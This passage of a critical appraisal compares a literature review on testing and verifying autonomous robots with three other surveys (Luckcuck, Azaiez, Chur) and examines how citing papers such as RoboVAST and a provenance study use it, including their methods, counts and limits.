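Only 9% of the survey's respondents worked in the automotive industry, compared with 33% in an earlier survey on model-based engineering by the same research group. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suggest that automotive employers may have forbidden people to disclose information about autonomous systems. If so, some of the largest private test programmes are missing from both the surveys and the research literature.

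## Other reviews of the field and how this one is cited

Other reviews can show how far this review's findings depend on its research question and search terms. Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed formal methods for robots, and Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues later did the same in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025). *Before autonomy takes control*, by Nils Chur and colleagues, instead surveys tests that run a robot's software.

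### Two surveys of formal methods

Luckcuck and colleagues asked what makes autonomous robots hard to specify and verify formally, which notations and tools researchers use in response, and what limits these have. In May 2018 they ran three queries on Google Scholar and went through the first five pages of results. They examined 156 papers and kept 63, all published from 2007 onwards.

Their search was small, but they aimed to explain the methods in detail as well as count them. They also included robots under human control, which Araujo and colleagues excluded, and mostly left out methods based on differential equations, which Araujo and colleagues included. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Araujo and colleagues used the earlier survey's list of papers to check their own search.

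Marie Farrell and Matt Luckcuck, who had worked on the first survey, joined Azaiez and colleagues to extend it to 2024. Their search returned 20,764 results, which they narrowed to 181 papers, first by filtering for keywords and then by reading. Of these, 130 use model checking. Runtime verification, or monitoring, is second with 24.

These results agree with the review. Of its 181 papers, 117 describe the robot as a transition system (a set of states and the steps between them), and the most common language for requirements is temporal logic (90 papers, plus 21 that use a probabilistic version). But the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the papers with a transition system also use model checking. Model checkers take transition systems and temporal logic as input, so anyone who finds many model-checking papers will also find many papers that use both.

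Azaiez and colleagues warn that their search terms may have biased the counts. Their query named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, so they cannot say how common these are compared with methods it did not name. They also left out the database of Springer, a major publisher of formal methods research, because it did not let them export what they needed. Araujo and colleagues searched the same three sources (Google Scholar, the ACM and the IEEE), so they may have missed some of the same work.

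The newer survey is more informative about machine learning, which the review covers poorly. In 31 of the 181 papers, researchers applied formal methods to a robot with at least one learned or similar component. The yearly number of such papers has grown since 2018 but was only six in 2024. Researchers used formal control synthesis noticeably more often for these robots than for others. In this approach, a program generates the robot's controller from the requirements, so the controller satisfies them by construction. The review has no category for this among its testing strategies.

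Azaiez and colleagues also report that the share of papers combining several formal approaches rose from 13% in the earlier survey to 17%. This would interest Mousavi and the other leaders of the Verifiability Node, who argue for combining techniques. But 13% of 63 papers is only about eight, so chance could easily explain the difference. The two surveys used different searches, and Azaiez and colleagues say that comparing them is not straightforward.

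### Robot tests and software-testing standards

Chur and colleagues wanted to know how far robotics researchers use the concepts in ISO 29119, a family of international standards for software testing. The standards distinguish, for example, between testing a single unit of code, several components together, and a whole system. They illustrated these concepts with a restaurant robot that takes orders, delivers food and clears tables.

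They searched Scopus for papers with the words "robot" and "test" in their titles and abstracts, restricted the results with robotics keywords, and obtained 21,068 papers. Their final set contains 247, including 49 from a separate manual search aimed especially at topics the main search had missed. The set may therefore overstate how much attention the rarer topics receive.

The largest group, 59 papers, concerns the test environment. Of these, 43 are about simulation and 13 about testing in the real world. Chur and colleagues call the 59 papers a majority, but these make up only 24% of the set. Only 26 papers concern the levels of testing, including three on unit tests, and five concern activities such as planning tests and evaluating their results. This suggests that researchers write much more about where to test a robot than about how to organise the testing.

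### Why the reviews rank methods differently

Temporal logics and model checkers are prominent in the 2022 review and simulation is prominent in the 2026 one, mainly because the two teams define "testing" differently. Araujo and colleagues include mathematical proofs, whereas Chur and colleagues cover only tests that run the software. For example, a paper that proves two modelled drones never collide, without running any drone software, could appear in the first review but not the second.

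The two results are therefore compatible. Simulation was the second most common strategy in the 2022 review and would have come first if its authors had left out formal verification.

Their selection rules probably widened the difference. Chur and colleagues required the word "test", which a paper on model checking may never use if it describes its work as "verification". Araujo and colleagues were stricter with papers that merely used a simulator. The two reviews therefore don't establish that researchers moved from proof to simulation between 2019 and 2026, and Azaiez and colleagues report general growth in formal methods for robots through 2024.

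| Review | Subject | Search results | Papers kept | Most common approach or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luckcuck and colleagues | Formal methods | 156 examined | 63 | Model checking |
| Araujo and colleagues | Testing, including proof and simulation | 10,709 | 195 | Formal verification |
| Azaiez and colleagues | Formal methods, including for learned components | 20,764 | 181 | Model checking |
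| Chur and colleagues | Tests that run the software | 21,068 | 247 | Simulation |

The number of search results is a poor measure of how thorough a review is. Azaiez and colleagues started with nearly twice as many results as Araujo and colleagues but kept fewer papers, because they used very broad search terms for a narrower subject.

Araujo and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of formal methods for robots by Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, who also found too little evidence of effectiveness and too little tool support. Jim Woodcock later helped lead the Verifiability Node with Mousavi, so the two teams may have shared some views from the start.

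### How much selection depends on judgement

Chur and colleagues measured how often two team members, working independently, agreed on whether to include a paper. The two agreed on 50% of 60 papers when judging by title, which is the rate expected if both had tossed coins. Agreement rose to 71% on 160 abstracts.

The team discussed the disagreements and decided to reject papers by title only in obvious cases. Araujo and colleagues rejected 88% of their results by title and reported no agreement rate. Their screening may have been more consistent, since different people applied different rules. Still, a second team following the same rules could well have chosen a set of papers noticeably different from their 195.

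The review's broadest findings would probably survive such a change. Formal verification leads the other strategies by too wide a margin for a few dozen different papers to reverse. Rankings based on small counts are less reliable. If seven papers use one kind of model and five use another, a few different decisions about titles could reverse the order.

### What citing papers take from the review

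By April 2026, OpenAlex, a free index of research publications, listed 73 works citing the review, including 25 from 2024 and 33 from 2025. This count does not distinguish papers that rely on one of the review's findings from those that mention it in passing.

Four papers that cite the review show the range of citing work, though they are not a representative sample. Argentina Ortega and Nico Hochgeschwender, who had studied Kelo's disinfection robot, co-wrote three of them, including *Before autonomy takes control*. The fourth acknowledges the same grant that partly supported the review.

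Chur and colleagues make the most substantial use of the review, citing it for the claim that people see robot testing as "fragmented and largely generic, often ad hoc". The review supports the first two descriptions well, because most of the measures it lists are generic or used in a single paper. "Ad hoc" is harder to justify from a review of publications, because it describes how people work. The interviews with robot developers are better evidence for it.

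Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) cite the review once, in passing, in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. The citation supports the statement that verification is "an important process for ensuring safe and correct behavior", which many other works could also support.

This is a missed opportunity, because the review's finding that few papers measure test adequacy would have given some numbers to support one of Leahy and colleagues' recommendations. Their research agenda, written on behalf of a working group with members from industry, universities and government, calls for, among other things, equivalents of code coverage for the models that autonomous systems use to plan and to diagnose faults. Code coverage measures how much of a program its tests have run, but a planner's mistakes may come from its model of the world even when its code is correct.

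None of the three other reviews criticises this one directly, and Azaiez and colleagues do not cite it. Chur and colleagues come closest to criticism when they say that the existing literature lacks a comprehensive overview of the testing process and that little of it offers a concise introduction. They are describing the field in general, but both points apply to this review. Its manuscript is 62 pages long, and its authors dropped the division into test planning, design, execution and analysis when they adapted SERP-test, so their results cannot show which stages of testing researchers neglect.

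### RoboVAST: a public tool for testing navigation

Frederik Pasch and colleagues cite the review at the start of *RoboVAST* for a general description of validation as deciding whether a system satisfies its requirements, which is looser than the review's own definition. The citation is background, but their system addresses some of the gaps in the review.

RoboVAST is an open-source program that generates navigation tests and runs them in simulation. A developer lists in one file what should vary. The program can then generate a floor plan, choose a route through it that the robot can follow, and place obstacles along the route. It runs each scenario several times because sensor noise and timing can make the same robot succeed in one run and fail in the next.

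Pasch and colleagues tried it on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in five simulated indoor maps. They ran 5,480 scenarios 20 times each, which took about seven hours on a computing cluster and produced more than 1,800 hours of simulated operation. The robot passed 98% of the analysed runs that tested how closely it followed an efficient path, 83% of those with degraded sensor data and 61% of those that tested safety. It failed a safety test if it came closer to an obstacle than a minimum distance, which included the 5 cm it needs to stop from full speed, so it could fail without colliding.

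About 94% of the safety failures occurred in scenarios where the robot failed all 20 times, a pattern that single runs would not have shown. Most of these failures therefore came from the situation and not from bad luck. Developers can reproduce such failures easily, which makes them easier to fix.

The percentages need some caution, however. At 20 runs each, the 1,872 safety scenarios should give 37,440 runs, but the reported successes and failures add up to only 25,966. Pasch and colleagues excluded runs that failed at startup because they considered these failures unrelated to the navigation software, and this presumably explains the difference. If some scenarios caused startup failures, for instance by placing an obstacle too close to the robot, the 61% could be misleading.

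Twenty runs can distinguish a scenario the robot usually passes from one it usually fails, which is what the team intended. A rarer failure, such as the 2% failure in the doorway example, would usually not occur in twenty runs.

Pasch and colleagues also define a coverage measure, the share of all feasible combinations of the chosen conditions that the tests include. Like situation coverage in the doorway example, this measure leaves out any condition the developer did not choose to vary. They report how many scenarios they ran but give no coverage percentage.

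RoboVAST narrows one gap, the lack of open-source tools designed for mobile robots, because it generates the rooms, routes and obstacles that an indoor robot must handle. The team also published its processed data, which could become a benchmark if other researchers apply their own methods to the same scenarios. RoboVAST does not address the lack of industrial evidence, since the team tested one robot with one navigation program, entirely in simulation.

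### Records that let others repeat a test

Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, extended RoboVAST to record the provenance of its data, meaning which inputs, programs and people produced each file. Published data are of limited use without this information. Their paper also cites the review, but it builds on RoboVAST.

A robot may get stuck in a doorway in one laboratory's simulation and pass through it in another's. The cause could be the navigation software, the width of the door or a setting for the robot's size. With a provenance record, a researcher can trace the failed run to the floor plan and configuration file it used. The records are machine-readable, so the researcher can search thousands of runs with a query.

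Ortega and colleagues found this harder than adding a few labels. Robotics has few shared vocabularies for describing data, so they had to invent some terms. Some important settings are also implicit. If a developer leaves a parameter at its default, for example, the tool has to find and record that value, because a later version of the software may use a different one.

This work removes an obstacle to the shared benchmarks that Araujo and colleagues call for. When two teams report different results on the same scenarios, they can use the records to help find out whether the testing methods or the set-ups differed. The records do not show how many of the robot's faults the tests found, so researchers still need a measure of effectiveness to decide which method is better.
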